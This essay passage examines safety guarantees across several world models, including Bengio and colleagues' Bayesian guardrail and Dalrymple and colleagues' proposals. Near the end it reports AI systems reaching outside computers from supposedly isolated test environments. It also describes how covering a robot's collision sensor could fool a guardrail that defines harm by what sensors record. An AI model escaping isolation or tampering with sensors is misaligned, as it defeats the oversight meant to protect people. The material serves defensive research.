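Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Proofs about software usually assume that memory keeps whatever a program stores there, but reading one row of memory cells over and over can change bits in a neighbouring row. Even many proofs would miss such an attack if they all shared this assumption.

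### Three ways to use several models

Suppose the engineers of a more ambitious robot have three world models and do not know which is right. For one proposed action, the first model gives a 0.1 percent probability of harm, the second 0.2 percent and the third 5 percent. The engineers' credences in the models (how probable they think each one is) are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. They will accept a risk of up to 1 percent.

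They could require the action to pass in each model separately. It passes in the first two and fails in the third, so they reject it. If the specification is a plain yes or no, like the hospital robot's, they need a proof in all three.

A safety guarantee that covers several world models requires a single system that is safe in all of them. Suppose cars keep left in one model and right in another. Each model has a safe way to drive, but a car that cannot tell which country it is in has no side that is safe in both.

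They could also compute the worst case over the set, which is 5 percent. For a fixed limit, the result is the same as checking each model, but the engineers also learn how far they are from passing, and the method can cover an infinite set, such as every walking speed up to 1.5 metres per second. It requires no credences, and the average cannot exceed 5 percent whatever credences somebody assigns to the three models.

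Finally, they could average the models by credence:

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.38 percent

The action is acceptable by this method. But two thirds of the average comes from the third model, so the result depends heavily on the engineers' credence in that model, which is the hardest to justify. If they moved 0.1 of their credence from the first model to the third, the average would rise to 0.87 percent.

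As in climate ensembles, averages are also sensitive to near-duplicate models. With equal weights, the three models average 1.8 percent. If somebody adds ten lightly edited versions of the first model and weights all thirteen equally, the average drops to 0.5 percent, even though the copies add no new information. The worst case stays at 5 percent, but relying on it means that a single far-fetched model can block everything the robot tries to do.

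### Caution weighted by evidence

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a compromise between the average and the worst case. They consider several theories of the world that fit the data equally well. One is right, though nobody knows which. Going with the majority of the theories can fail if the right one is in the minority, but the highest estimate of harm from any of them is never below the right theory's estimate.

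Some real theories fit the data better than others, so Bengio and colleagues update the credences with Bayes' theorem. After each observation, they multiply each theory's credence by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescale all the credences to add up to 1. The true theory can lose credence through bad luck, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its credence never falls below δ times its starting value, where δ is a small number that the engineers choose. For example, if the true theory starts at 1/3 and δ is 0.05, there is at most a 5 percent chance that its credence will ever fall below 1/60.

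A guardrail, meaning a program that approves or rejects proposed actions, can therefore discard theories whose credence has become tiny and use the highest probability of harm given by any remaining theory. It ranks the theories by credence and keeps each one whose credence is at least a fraction α of the total credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the starting credence of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate.

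Suppose the three models in the example started with equal credence and δ is 0.05. Then α must be below 1/60, or about 0.017. The third model, with a credence of 0.05, stays in the set, so the bound is 5 percent and the guardrail rejects the action. If further data reduced the third model's credence to 0.01, the guardrail could drop it, and the bound would fall to 0.2 percent.

Longer lists of theories make the guardrail more cautious. With 1,000 theories that start out equally probable, α must be below 0.00005, so a far-fetched theory can remain in the set for a long time. Choosing a smaller δ has the same effect.

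Bengio and colleagues also derive a simpler rule for data drawn independently from an unchanging source. The guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of credence and estimated probability of harm, which is the third one in the example. After enough data, that theory's estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The theorem does not establish how much data is needed, and an agent that learns as it acts does not produce independent data.

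They compared guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and its rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, which makes 1,024 candidate theories. Any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. They ran 10,000 games for each guardrail:

- Averaging over the theories prevented all explosions when the permitted risk was low, but allowed many when it was higher.
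- Taking the worst case with a very small α led the guardrail to reject almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little.
- With α close to 1, the guardrail considered few theories besides the most probable one, and explosions were frequent. In between, the worst case performed much like the average.
- A guardrail that knew the true theory still allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 percent per action. Twenty-five actions with that risk have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one.

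In every game the hidden string was one of the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment did not test what happens when the truth is missing from the list. The theorems also assume that the true theory starts with a credence above zero. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, updating favours the listed theories that best predict the data, and these may be badly wrong about a rare harm. Bengio and colleagues describe this requirement as an open problem and hope that bounds based on partial theories could avoid it.

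The hospital robot can fail in this way on a wet floor, where it might brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared and need two seconds and one metre to stop. A person could cover 3 metres in that time, so the robot would have to start braking 4 metres away, but it waits until the person is 2.5 metres away. If every theory on the list assumes a dry floor, a year of dry days will make the engineers more confident in one of the theories without revealing the problem.

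### If none of the models is adequate

No theorem supplies the probability that the list omits something important, but engineers can include an estimate. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that none of their three models is adequate, and assume the worst in that case, which is that harm is certain. The average then becomes:

0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.3 percent

| Result from the three models | Bound if one of them is adequate | Bound with a 10 percent chance that none is |
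|---|---|---|
| Harm is impossible in every model | 0 | 10 percent |
| Average by credence | 0.38 percent | 10.3 percent |
| Worst case | 5 percent | 14.5 percent |

Better proofs would do little to lower the figures in the last column. Ruling out harm in all three models would lower the average only from 10.3 to 10 percent, while reducing the chance of inadequacy from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower it to 1.4 percent. A fourth model helps if it covers some possibilities that the others miss. If it accounted for 4 of the 10 percentage points and gave a 1 percent probability of harm, the bound would drop to 6.4 percent. A model that merely restated the first would not change the bound.

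It is pessimistic to assume that harm is certain when no model is adequate. If the chance of harm in that case were 20 percent, the total chance of harm would be 2.3 percent. But the engineers would need a reason for choosing 20 percent, and they can't get one from inadequate models.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a guarantee similarly weakens for systems that act over many steps. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. When ε is one in 1,000, this bound is 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. This decline is a good argument for their suggestion to deploy a system for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again.

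The assumption that an AI system is isolated from the outside world can also fail. To get better verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI system that interacts only with a proof-checking program, reasoning that it would never have the chance to do anything significant in the real world. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported tests in which AI systems reached outside computers from environments that were supposed to be isolated.

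### What a second world model adds

A safety property proved in several world models can deserve more trust than one proved in a single model, but only if the additional models might be adequate where the first is not. Call a model adequate for a property if a proof of the property in that model guarantees it in reality. A property proved in two models then holds in reality as long as either of them is adequate. This is the case in which Orzack and Sober accepted robustness, except that a model needs to be adequate and not literally true. The probability that at least one model is adequate is:

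*P*(first adequate) + *P*(second adequate and first not)

Proving a safety guarantee in a second world model increases the chance that at least one model is adequate by the probability that the second is adequate and the first is not. If each model has an 80 percent chance of being adequate and the chances are independent, the second model raises the chance that at least one is adequate from 80 to 96 percent. If the second is adequate only when the first is, the chance remains 80 percent.

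A second model adds the most when it drops an assumption that the first proof might depend on. Suppose the hospital engineers had begun with a model in which people walk in straight lines, and had proved the robot safe if it brakes only when somebody's path is going to cross its own. In a second model, where people can turn at any moment, the proof fails because a person walking alongside the robot may step in front of it. The rule of braking at 2.5 metres can be proved safe in both models. The second model allows every movement that the first allows, so the engineers could rely on the second proof alone.

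Sometimes neither of two models contains the other, and a proof is needed in each. A model of a program's logic can cover every input but usually treats memory as perfect. A model of the memory chip can represent how bits flip but cannot practically represent the whole program. Proving that no sequence of reads can change a neighbouring row of memory justifies an assumption used in every proof about the software.

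Proving the guarantee in a second model adds nothing if that model has the same abstraction as the first. The hospital model rewritten in another formal language still has a dry floor and a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second. A second proof checker can catch only mistakes in the proof, and the risk of missing one is already small, since Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

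Using several world models also helps less when they share a specification. The robot could park across a fire exit and still satisfy "never touches a person while moving" in all of them. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications and having AI systems find cases where two of them disagree. Engineers can also test a specification with a world model in which the system should fail. If the verifier still certifies the robot in a model where it has no brakes, the specification is probably empty.

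World models by the same author are likely to have the same gaps, since someone who overlooks wet floors in one model may overlook them in the next. This also applies when the author is an AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs. A hundred world models written by one language model may well omit the same things, just as its programs may fail on the same inputs.

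Adding a model can be worthwhile even if no data collected so far could favour it over the existing one. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in their definition of harm. In one, harm is actual injury to people, and in the other, it is whatever the recording system reports. As long as the recording system works, both theories fit the data equally well, and their relative credence never changes. They differ on actions such as covering a robot's collision sensor. A guardrail that used only the second theory would allow this, because a covered sensor reports no injuries. If the first theory classifies tampering as harmful, a guardrail that takes the worst case over both would reject the action before it happened.
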